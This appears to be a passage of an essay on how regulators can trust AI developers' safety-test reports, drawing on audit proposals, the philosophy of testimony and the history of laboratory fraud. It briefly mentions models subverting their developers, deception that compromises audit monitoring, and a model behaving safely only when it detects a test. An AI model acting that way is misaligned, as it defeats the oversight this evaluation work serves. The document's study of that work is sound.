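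Levy and Perl's own figures for language models include a case of this kind. When someone introduces random typing errors into a prompt, the scores often fail the normality test. Levy and Perl report that RoMA was still accurate in two cases where exhaustive calculation gave the true answer. It estimated that the model would withstand 94.44 per cent of the alterations in the first case, where the true figure was 94.61, and 93.94 per cent in the second, where it was 93.84. The second estimate is slightly too favourable to the model, which is acceptable in an estimate, but an upper bound on the failure rate should rarely fall below the true rate.

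The Hoeffding margin is also enormous for rare failures. Levy and Perl say a developer can use the inequality to calculate how many samples it needs to certify a rate of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence. The answer is about 2.3 billion billion photographs, even if RoMA's estimate for each one is zero. At a million photographs a second, that would take more than 70,000 years. Counting failures would require 4.6 billion tests without a failure, which would take about an hour and a quarter at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and might keep some safe systems from qualifying.

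A more basic problem is that gRoMA applies RoMA only to inputs that the network classifies correctly. Suppose a braking system misses the pedestrian in one of every 100 clear photographs. gRoMA would exclude the missed photographs before calculating its score, so the system could still get an excellent score on the other 99. The score therefore measures how reliably correct answers stay correct when the input is slightly disturbed, which is only part of what a regulator means by a failure rate.

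Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. The method does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed domain, and random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their braking example sets out the procedure without measuring a real system. If the scores don't follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain until they do, for instance by replacing typing errors with words of similar meaning, and stating which inputs the certificate leaves out. But people do make typing errors, and if the tester can exchange the authority's domain for a more convenient one, the authority loses much of the control that the first stage gave it.

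The best part of the proposal, which doesn't depend on RoMA, is that an authority could publish a failure-rate limit and a domain in advance, and any tester could then draw random inputs from that domain and count the failures. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, this takes 3,000 tests without a failure, compared with about 1.5 million inputs under Hoeffding's inequality. The authority would also need a rule for combining runs, because a single retest can give a wrong result by chance and so can't by itself confirm or refute the first.

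### Independent testing of leading models

Few recipients could do all this themselves, so the proposal usually means sending a specialist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what such specialists would need in order to examine the companies that build the most capable models. It proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

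| Level | Duration | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | Problems in whatever they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
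| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a certain dangerous ability. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to check that it ran them as described. They also compare statistical signatures of the models' behaviour to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at this level to catch a company that has selectively reported favourable results. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for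 frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and they consider the two higher levels not yet feasible.

Practice at the end of 2025 was well below this. Most outside evaluators had only the same access as customers. They usually worked under confidential contracts and examined a model once, even though companies kept changing their systems afterwards. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first audits to reach AAL-1 was a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

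Governments have also tested models together through an international network of AI safety institutes. The network has published three joint exercises, but they offer little evidence on whether different testers get the same answer. In the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore ran the models, France and Korea tried variations, and the other participants mainly translated tasks and judged the answers in their own languages. Three institutes ran the hacking puzzles from a shared baseline, but Seah and colleagues were studying which settings change a model's success rate, and they say the results were not the main focus.

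Adan and colleagues examined the documented roles of all ten members of the network in these exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises, but there is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation, which the lead institute ran and scored with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues caution that a role may have gone unreported and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen the roles they had. Still, a country's name on a joint report doesn't show that its institute could repeat the test.

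### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators gained much better access in late 2026. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic can't block. Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

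OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

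Fresh tests give the regulator evidence about the model, but they don't show how many earlier runs the developer left out. An evaluator inside the company who can read its logs and talk to its staff has a chance of finding those runs.

These arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) interpreted the document as a sign that no government regulation would follow for now. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that the companies and the government had not settled who would fund the evaluators, what they would see or who they would report to.

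The European Commission has more power under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The article does not require it to evaluate every model. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers's finding that providers largely certify themselves in the Act's separate category of high-risk systems, which includes some used in hiring and policing.

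### Cost and secrecy

The obvious objection to this view is the expense. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and a million dollars or more at AAL-2. The two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. Customers and small insurers can't pay that much for every model they use.

Much of that money would pay for expert time and for work inside the company. Just repeating 3,000 prompts should be far cheaper, and one competent tester can serve many recipients. Automation may also make audits cheaper, though Brundage and colleagues think more thorough testing could use up the savings. Testing for extremely low failure rates is prohibitively expensive whoever does it, so that expense is not an argument against independent testing specifically.

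A tester funded for a single project may also be unable to repeat it. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, all of which relied on grants, credits or other resources that would run out. In one, a team in Barcelona evaluated a medical system using scans that African clinicians had helped to collect. The evaluation needed only one consumer graphics card, so hardware costs had not kept the African institutions from doing the analysis. They lacked the necessary expertise and staff, and authority over the evaluation, so cheap access to computers alone would not have enabled them to repeat the work.

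Developers have their own reason to resist outside testers, who might leak trade secrets or information useful to an attacker. Other industries have ways to handle this risk, such as the isolated "clean rooms" where companies let selected outsiders examine confidential files before a merger. Brundage and colleagues want similar environments for AI, where the auditor can't take the company's secrets and the company can't watch the auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

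Keeping the tests secret stops a developer from preparing the model for them, but it also stops anyone else from repeating the auditor's work. If the auditor publishes the prompts, other people can run them, but the next model may have been trained on them. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by publishing the method for generating prompts and drawing new ones each time, much as Jackson's reader draws new numbers. This works well when a stated procedure can generate the prompts, but less well when a test's value depends on an expert's ingenuity.

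### Who pays the tester

A regulator who sends an independent tester still relies on someone else's report, and the company being tested often pays the person who writes it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has significant other business with an AI company should evaluate it from the inside.

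Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and that a public body supervise the auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Anthropic has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

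Independent funding would not remove every source of pressure, because a company can also control access to its staff. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC, OpenAI disputed that account and said it remained committed to working with external assessors. One of the two also said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, an evaluator who depends on interviews would learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

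A tester paid by the developer still gives the regulator better evidence than the developer's report alone if the tester draws fresh prompts, publishes the counts and risks being contradicted by a second tester. The regulator can improve the evidence further by choosing the tester herself.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

An honest and well-funded tester can still repeat a bad test. If the developer's scorer overlooks half of all harmful answers, a rerun with the same scorer will have the same error. After two runs of 3,000 tests in which the scorer finds no harmful answers, the regulator would calculate a bound of 1 in 2,000 on the failure rate, when the correct bound is 1 in 1,000. More runs will lower both figures, but the calculated bound will always be half what it should be, and the agreement between the two testers will make the error harder to suspect.

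Something similar could easily happen with the scoring methods in the joint exercises. In the fraud and leakage tests, two language models served as judges alongside human annotators. Adan and colleagues note that the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that reran those tests with the same judges would repeat their mistakes. People who speak the languages are best placed to catch these mistakes, but the annotators in the exercise could consult the automated verdicts while making their own. Some may have accepted verdicts they would not have reached alone, which would make the measured agreement between annotators and automated judges too high.

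The instructions for a judge can be wrong as well. Seah and colleagues first gave their judges a list of ways to fail and no definition of a pass. The judges sometimes flagged a failure when the model had behaved properly, so the organisers rewrote the instructions to define both outcomes. They found the fault by examining what the judges did. Repeating the test with the original instructions would probably have produced the same false failures.

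Other mistakes lie in the choice of tasks. Barnett and Thiergart discuss three assumptions behind tests for dangerous abilities: that the testers have thought of all the relevant threats, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. If a model could cause harm by a route that nobody considered, every repetition of the test will miss it. Repetition will also miss an ability that would have appeared only with a prompting method none of the testers knew. Barnett and Thiergart propose an outside review of the assumptions, which is a different job from running the test again.

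A tester can guard against inheriting the original test's mistakes by writing new prompts and using a different scorer. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free to define their own measures instead of just validating the company's. But changing the test makes it a worse check on the original report. If the developer found no failures and the auditor finds 20 with different prompts and a different scorer, the developer may have been dishonest, or the auditor may have tested cases the developer overlooked. A regulator with enough money should therefore order both an exact repetition, to check the report, and a new test, to check the original test's design.

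## The view that a report from a reliable source is enough

A regulator who orders both an exact repetition and a new test will still learn the results from somebody else's report, and sending another tester to check the first would only give her another report. Those who take a generous view of testimony don't see this as a problem. People learn most of what they know, including most of their science, from others, so a rule that treated reports as worthless would also discount much of what they know about physics and medicine.

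### How much science rests on testimony

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could look into some of these himself, but he doesn't have time to look into them all, and after struggling with freshman calculus he doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity.

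Hardwig argues that such beliefs are still rational. If an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has them, then the layperson has good reasons to believe it too. The layperson's reasons are unusual because they are about the expert. They indicate that the expert did the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for the conclusion itself. A chain of such reports must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

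Hardwig's main example is a 99-author physics paper on charmed particles, which exist for only a tiny fraction of a second. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 of the events they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. In his view, either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community knows it.

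If the regulator had to reject a failure rate just because she didn't see the tests, the 99 physicists would have to reject their own paper. This is a convincing argument against the view that a report can never be enough, but it doesn't show that any particular report is enough. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such faults matter less among fellow experts, who can test each other's arguments and will notice a colleague's bias. A developer always has an interest in the outcome of its own safety tests, and a regulator who sees only the result can't examine the tests as a colleague could. On Hardwig's own account, she may reasonably ask for more than the developer's word.

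Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, thinks scientists could manage without trusting each other. For him, trusting a colleague means assuming she has good reasons for what she reports. Relying on her means assuming only that she can base her reports on good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters in this way, although even Ty Cobb, with the highest career average, succeeded only 366 times in 1,000.

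But someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true. That may be enough for a scientist deciding what to try next, but a regulator about to let a product onto the market needs more. Machery's practical advice to look for genuine signs of competence and good intentions suits the regulator better. He quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after seeing exciting early results, and later discovered that the colleague had been making data up.

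### Whether a report passes on warrant or creates it

Speakers can lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks what reason a hearer has to take their word. Tyler Burge answered in 1993 that people may accept what someone presents to them as true, if they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. They don't first need evidence that speakers are usually right. Burge also held that the hearer's warrant depends partly on the speaker's, so that testimony passes warrant from one person to another.

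Jennifer Lackey argues that people can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it herself. In her best-known example, a schoolteacher who believes in creationism teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils come to know things that she doesn't believe. Lackey concludes that the reliability of the speaker's statements is what matters, whatever the speaker believes.

Suppose a company's spokesman privately disbelieves its failure figures but always publishes exactly what the test team counted. Lackey would say that the regulator can learn the count from him, while a follower of Burge could trace the regulator's warrant past him to the test team. Suppose instead that a sincere engineer reports no failures after using a scorer that overlooks half of them. She has no good warrant to pass on, and her statements are not reliable either. As Coliva (2025) says in *Hinge trust*,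 a trustworthy speaker is both sincere and knowledgeable about what she says.

The regulator can't decide whether to believe the developer's report by consulting a warrant that exists only in the developer's records or its engineers' heads. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that even Burge allows the hearer some justification that doesn't depend on the speaker's. Goldman concentrates on this kind because it is all that a hearer can use when deciding whom to believe. The regulator is in the same position, since a sound report and an invented one can be identically worded.

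She can also lose whatever entitlement she began with by learning more about the speaker. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A developer is like that speaker if it reports how often a model will fail in hospitals but has tested it only in its laboratory.

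### How a non-expert can judge an expert

Goldman proposes that a novice faced with rival experts can use five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) accepts that these signs are useful but denies that a novice can apply them without already having some expertise. His criticism is strongest for the first two. A well-prepared debater will look better than a genuine expert who debates badly, and a large developer can afford good debaters. The regulator may not hear a debate, because often nobody else has tested the model and can reply to the developer.

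Agreement among experts supports a claim only to the extent that they reached their opinions independently. If five consultants endorse a failure rate after reading the developer's report, the regulator still has one source. Independence is usually harder to judge than in this example. Levy observes that scientists constantly rely on each other for good reasons, so it takes detailed knowledge of their field to judge whether they have relied on each other too much.

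To rely on a source's credentials, a reader needs to know who awards them and how the awarding body checks them. Other industries have institutions for this. The developer's interests are the easiest item on the list to establish, and they are a reason against taking its word, though an interest in the result does not prove that anyone distorted it.

The track record is the best of the five for this purpose, because later experience can support or contradict a failure rate. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse, which takes an astronomer to predict but which anyone can see. Similarly, a regulator can compare what a developer reported about its earlier models with what happened once people used them, provided that somebody recorded the failures and people used the models much as the developer had tested them.

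Levy concludes that the criteria only let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. That may be true of a member of the public with a search engine, but a regulator can hire statisticians. Goldman distinguishes novices who judge experts from experts who judge each other. Experts can compare another expert's opinions with their own, which Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. The regulator's statisticians could rescore 100 of the developer's transcripts and check how often their scores match the developer's.

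Even without experts, the regulator can make the kind of checks Goldman suggests for a juror, who can find out whether an eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. She could use computer logs to help check whether the 3,000 tests took place. To check whether the scorer recognises harmful answers, she could slip 20 that everyone agrees are harmful into the batch. If the scorer caught all 20, she would have her own evidence, though far from perfect, of its reliability on such answers. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share it misses would be about 14 per cent.

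### What a small doubt about the source costs

A hypothetical calculation, not taken from these philosophers, shows how much depends on the source. Suppose a developer reports no failures in 4,603 independent tests, the number needed to show with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The regulator wants to know whether the model fails once in 10,000 uses or once in 100. A model with the lower rate would pass every test about 63 per cent of the time, while one with the higher rate would do so with a probability of about 8 in 10^21. A regulator who had watched the tests would therefore have seen a result about 8 × 10^19 times more likely at the lower rate than at the higher.

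Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer would have issued a clean report whatever happened. The cause might be fraud, but it might also be a broken scorer or a mix-up of files. If f is this chance, p the failure rate and n the number of tests, then

P(clean report) = f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^n.

If f is 1 per cent, the probability of a clean report is about 63.5 per cent on the better rate and almost exactly 1 per cent on the worse. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 8 × 10^19 to about 63. If the regulator began by thinking the two rates equally likely, she should still give the worse one a probability of about 1.6 per cent.

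Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. There is always at least a 1 per cent chance of a clean report, so the ratio can't exceed 100 even if the alternative is a perfect model. With these two rates, the ratio peaks at about 90 after some 900 tests and then declines, because a model that fails once in 10,000 uses will eventually fail a test too. The doubt also means that the regulator can claim the bound of 1 in 1,000 with only about 98 per cent confidence after 4,603 tests, and couldn't claim any useful bound with more than 99 per cent confidence after any number of tests.

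A better source makes much more difference. If the chance of a baseless clean report were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the same tests would give a ratio of about 630. A second tester who drew new prompts and also found no failures would raise the original ratio from 63 to about 4,000. This assumes that the second tester also has a 1 in 100 chance of a baseless clean report and that no single fault could spoil both reports. If both testers used the same broken scorer, the second report would add very little.

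This is a special case of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's 2003 model of partly reliable witnesses. In their model, a witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and gives a particular answer with a fixed probability, whether or not that answer is true. The 1 per cent could be the product of a 2 per cent chance that the developer is unreliable and a 50 per cent chance that an unreliable developer would announce a clean result.

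Their approach also lets a report change the hearer's opinion of the witness. Suppose the regulator had given the better rate only a 1 per cent chance before the report arrived. If she had watched the tests herself, a clean run would leave her practically certain of the better rate. Because she has only the report, she should raise that rate's probability to about 39 per cent, and she should also think it about 62 per cent likely that the report would have been clean whatever the tests showed. A surprisingly good result therefore gives her reason to examine the developer more closely as well as to think better of the model.

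All these figures depend on the 1 per cent, which the regulator cannot easily measure. By the rule of three, she would need about 300 earlier reports, all checked and all well founded, to show at 95 per cent confidence that the developer issues a baseless report less than 1 per cent of the time. Hardly any developer can have reported on that many models. Even then, a baseless report about a model that happened to be good would look well founded. The 1 per cent will therefore probably remain a judgement, and anyone who reports 8 × 10^19 or a similar figure to a regulator leaves that judgement out.

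### Whether statistics can justify belief

Some philosophers would have doubts even if the regulator had run every test itself. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million has a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing, yet most philosophers deny that she knows before the draw that she will lose. Hamami explains that people are reluctant to assert flatly that a ticket will lose, and that if its owner knew it would lose, it would be hard to see why she kept it. But if she later reads in a newspaper's list of winning numbers that she lost, she does seem to know it, even though the list may be more likely to contain a misprint than her ticket was to win.

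The puzzle arises even when there may be no winner. Keith DeRose imagines a billionaire who gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one number from 100 million. There is a 99 per cent chance that nobody has won, but the ticket holders still don't seem to know that they have lost. Anyone who claims to know that a model will get through the day without a failure faces the same difficulty, even if it probably will.

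Courts face a similar problem. In 1986, Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a case in which a taxi causes an accident, and the only evidence about who owned it is that one company runs 60 per cent of the town's taxis. Most people would not hold the company liable on that basis, though they might if a fallible witness had seen the taxi's colour. Thomson argues that this is because the accident helped cause the witness's report but did not help cause the company's market share.

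David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that good legal evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the conclusion had been false. If another company's taxi had caused the accident, the witness would probably have named another colour, but the market shares would have been the same. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives. If a company will be held liable because of its market share, however its drivers behave, it gains nothing in court from careful driving.

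A test record does well by both standards. The model's own behaviour produced the answers, and a model that failed often would almost certainly have failed some of the tests. Easwaran makes the same point about random tests for primes, which a prime is certain to pass and a composite number is very unlikely to pass, whereas the odds in a lottery are the same whether a given ticket wins or loses. A regulator who approved a model because 99 per cent of earlier models had turned out well would be relying on evidence much more like a market share, and would give the developer no reason to make that model safe.

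Martin Smith's account is less favourable to tests. He holds that evidence gives a belief "normic support" if it would take a special explanation for the evidence to be true and the belief false. A witness's false report that a taxi was red needs an explanation like bad light or a lie, but a lottery win does not. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests by luck alone. By Smith's standard, the tests therefore seem to give no normic support to the claim that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. However, the developer's report does give normic support to the claim that the model passed the tests, because a false report would need a special explanation.

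Smith's standard may be good for verdicts, but it is a poor guide for setting a safety limit. The calculation above showed that an error in the report can be far more likely than bad luck in the tests, even though only the error would have an explanation. A regulator needs to know how often she will be wrong, and the people harmed by her mistakes will hardly care whether someone can explain them.

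Sarah Moss argued in 2018 that people can know probabilities as well as plain facts, which leaves a role for knowledge here. A regulator might then know that a model very probably fails less than once in 1,000 uses without knowing that it actually does. On Moss's account, a court whose only evidence is market shares lacks even this kind of knowledge about the defendant, because it has not ruled out that this accident was an exception.

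Hamami objects that a test can track the truth of one claim without tracking what follows from it. If n is prime, then no number below n is a witness. Someone who knew from 15 random checks that n is prime could deduce that some other number, which she never checked, is not a witness. But her checks didn't track that, because she would still believe the number wasn't a witness even if it were. Hamami compares this to an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three-quarters are black. After a long series of white balls, few people would say they know that the next one won't be black, and he concludes that the person who ran the checks doesn't know that n is prime either.

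Hamami's argument doesn't carry over to a failure rate. A rate below 1 in 1,000 implies nothing about what the model will do with any particular prompt, so the regulator can accept it without claiming to know how the model will handle the next one. The argument would apply only if a developer claimed that its model never fails.

A recipient who needs a rate can therefore use test statistics. An insurer can set a premium from a failure rate, and a public authority can compare it with a limit, whether or not philosophers would say that either of them knows the rate. Someone who needs a verdict on one case needs more than a rate. If a patient wants to know whether a system gave her the wrong dose on Tuesday, the failure rate alone gives her the same kind of evidence that the odds give a lottery ticket owner about whether the ticket won. She should ask for the record of what the system did that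 day.

### What a report cannot support

Whatever the recipient needs, there are some things she can't learn from the report itself, such as whether its source is truthful. Wright (2012) gives the example of asking Smith the time in *Replies Part IV*. Smith glances at his watch and says it is eight o'clock, so it is probably eight. But if Smith said it was eight and it is eight, then he told the truth. Every step seems correct, yet the argument shouldn't make anyone surer of Smith's truthfulness, because the first step already depended on it.

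Philosophers call this transmission failure. The term concerns whether warrant passes from premises to a conclusion in one person's reasoning, not from one person to another. Wright explains the failure using authenticity-conditions, which are things one could not doubt without also doubting the method of inquiry, whatever its result. He suggests that the result of an inquiry can't entitle anyone to claim warrant for such a condition. A zoo visitor can see that an animal is a zebra, but she can't tell just by looking that it is not a mule painted to look like one. Similarly, if a model might behave safely only when it detects a test, a clean test record alone can't rule that out.

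An inquiry can still produce evidence that something is wrong with it. Someone who measures a water tank to work out its capacity may get different lengths for the same edge and begin to doubt the tape. Consistent measurements may reassure him that the tank is regular, but only if he already assumes that the tape hasn't stretched. Wright argues that the measurer can't finish more confident than he started that all the necessary conditions hold. Similarly, a regulator has good reason to doubt a developer's report if its counts don't add up, but counts that add up don't show that the developer included every run.

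This affects at least two of the assumptions behind the claim based on 3,000 tests. One is that the scorer would have recognised a failure. The absence of failures can't show this, since a scorer that recognised nothing would have given the same result. Another is that the developer disclosed all its results. A sentence in the report saying so can't add much for someone who doubts it, though the regulator may learn from it what the developer is claiming, and perhaps whom to hold responsible if the claim is false.

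Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs independent grounds for believing a speaker. Those Wright calls conservatives say she needs such grounds to think Smith is telling the truth before she can learn the time from him. Liberals say it is enough that she has no reason to think otherwise. The dispute matters less to a regulator than to someone asking the time, because the developer's interest in the result already gives the regulator a reason for caution, so even a liberal could tell her to look for independent grounds.

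A track record gives the regulator such grounds only if she doesn't build it from the developer's own reports. Suppose the developer has reported low failure rates for three earlier models. She believes the reports, concludes that the three rates were low, and notes that the developer has been right three times out of three. She could reach the same perfect score for a developer that had invented all three figures. To find out how reliable the developer is, she has to learn about the earlier models' failures in some other way, such as from accident records or her own tester, and compare them with the developer's reports.

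## How other industries get test results accepted by those who did not run them

To check a developer's track record, a regulator has to learn about earlier failures from someone other than the developer, which she can hardly arrange alone. Regulators of chemicals, aircraft and industrial equipment have accepted other people's test results for decades, under rules about how testers work and who inspects them. Each system has also let through results it should have stopped.

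### A laboratory that made up its results

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States pays for the safety tests, often at a contract laboratory, and sends the reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), in Illinois, was the largest such laboratory in the early 1970s. The Amicus Journal (1983) reported that IBT did 22,000 toxicology studies in 25 years. According to Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), IBT ran an estimated 35 to 40 per cent of all American toxicology tests.

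In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also relied on IBT for tests of drugs and food additives, noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies. Investigators then learned that mice at the laboratory regularly drowned in their feeding troughs and rotted before anyone could examine them. The laboratory's raw data had an abbreviation for this, TBD/TDA, in which TBD stood for "too badly decomposed". *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes untrained staff, poor records and invented data at IBT. The laboratory had also submitted data on rats that it had previously reported dead.

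The agencies rejected several hundred studies, and manufacturers had to retest hundreds of chemicals. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported 801 invalid tests on a group of 140 chemicals. A federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government. One of them had come to IBT from Monsanto, its largest customer, and later went back.

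IBT would have done well on several of Goldman's signs of a good expert, because it had long experience, many clients and more work than any competitor. The regulator had little reason to suspect its reports except where the figures contradicted each other, and noticing those contradictions took close reading. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* reports that a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other companies.

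### What an inspector can check

Regulators responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The FDA's version took effect in June 1979. The EPA issued its own in November 1983, less than two weeks after the date that EPA (1983) gives for the IBT convictions. The rules cover everything from the size of the animal rooms to the calibration of the scales, but four duties matter most to someone who will only see the report:

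1. Before the study starts, its director signs a plan that sets out the method. Any later departure from the plan goes on record with a reason.
2. Staff write down observations as they make them, with a date and a signature, and the laboratory archives these raw data.
3. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work in progress and compares the final report with the raw data. It also keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies.
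4. The laboratory opens its premises and records to government inspectors.

The regulator still receives a report, but an inspector can pick any figure in it and ask for the notebook entry or tissue sample behind it. Under FDA's *Compliance Program Guidance Manual*, comparing the report with the raw data is part of an audit. D'Alessandro wanted a competent reader of a proof to be able to check any step she chooses, and GLP lets an inspector do something similar with an experiment. A dishonest laboratory that forges a notebook also has to forge matching feeding records, body weights and tissue slides.

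These arrangements work only if inspectors visit the laboratories. GAO found that the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of about 1,400 that had sent it studies. Over those five years, the EPA's team shrank from eight inspectors to four. If inspectors had picked 5 per cent of the laboratories at random each year, any one laboratory would have had a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without a visit. The EPA instead gave priority to laboratories it had not visited for a long time, but GAO found errors and gaps in the database it used to choose them. The FDA aimed to visit every laboratory about every two years. From 2005 to 2012, the two agencies between them inspected the same 37 laboratories 170 times, often without knowing each other's plans.

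Most of the visits also took place after the EPA had approved the pesticide. Officials said that no inspection in the previous five years had led them to refuse or revoke an approval, though they had sometimes ordered a company to repeat a study. Such inspections can still deter fraud, but they give an official deciding whether to approve a pesticide very little new evidence about the study under review.

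ENSSER, a European network of scientists, raises a more basic objection, that GLP does not guarantee a study's scientific quality and that contract laboratories have an interest in pleasing the companies that pay them. It cites a second American fraud, at Craven Laboratories, which came to light in the 1990s. That case is weak evidence against the rules, because Craven measured pesticide residues in crops, and the EPA's rules did not cover such work until 1989. But ENSSER is right about quality, because a laboratory can follow every rule and keep accurate records of a useless experiment, such as one that tests the wrong dose on the wrong species.

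Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) makes missing results easier to detect than an ordinary test report can, because a study that a company commissioned and then withheld should still appear on the laboratory's master schedule. But an inspector at one laboratory will not see which studies the company commissioned from another, and drug companies have long been able to choose which of their trials to publish.

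### Accepting another country's data

Pesticide makers sell in many countries, and without an agreement each country could demand its own tests. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up in 1981, a member country must accept safety data from another if the laboratory used the OECD's test methods and followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* reports that the system includes 38 member countries and seven others.

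The foreign regulator receives the same report as before and an assurance from the laboratory's own government. To give that assurance, the government must run a working inspection programme and must have inspected the laboratory. The participating countries take turns evaluating each other's programmes. A regulator in Tokyo therefore relies on an inspector in Washington whose programme other governments have evaluated, and doesn't have to judge the laboratory herself. Under the agreement she accepts the data, but she can still decide that the chemical is too dangerous.

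The system gives laboratories a reason to want inspections. Manufacturers and trade associations complained to GAO that the EPA inspected laboratories too rarely. A laboratory that can't prove it follows GLP may have its data refused abroad and lose foreign business. One American laboratory told GAO of a study that the Netherlands had rejected in 2011.

The OECD's latest estimate, in OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, is that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €309.5 million a year after costs. Two-thirds of that comes from new pesticides. The OECD assumed that companies introduce 11 of them a year, each in an average of 3.5 regions, and that testing one costs €21.5 million. It also assumed that, without the agreement, each further region would reject 35 per cent of the data and make the company repeat those tests. The extra cost would be

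11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 = €206.9 million.
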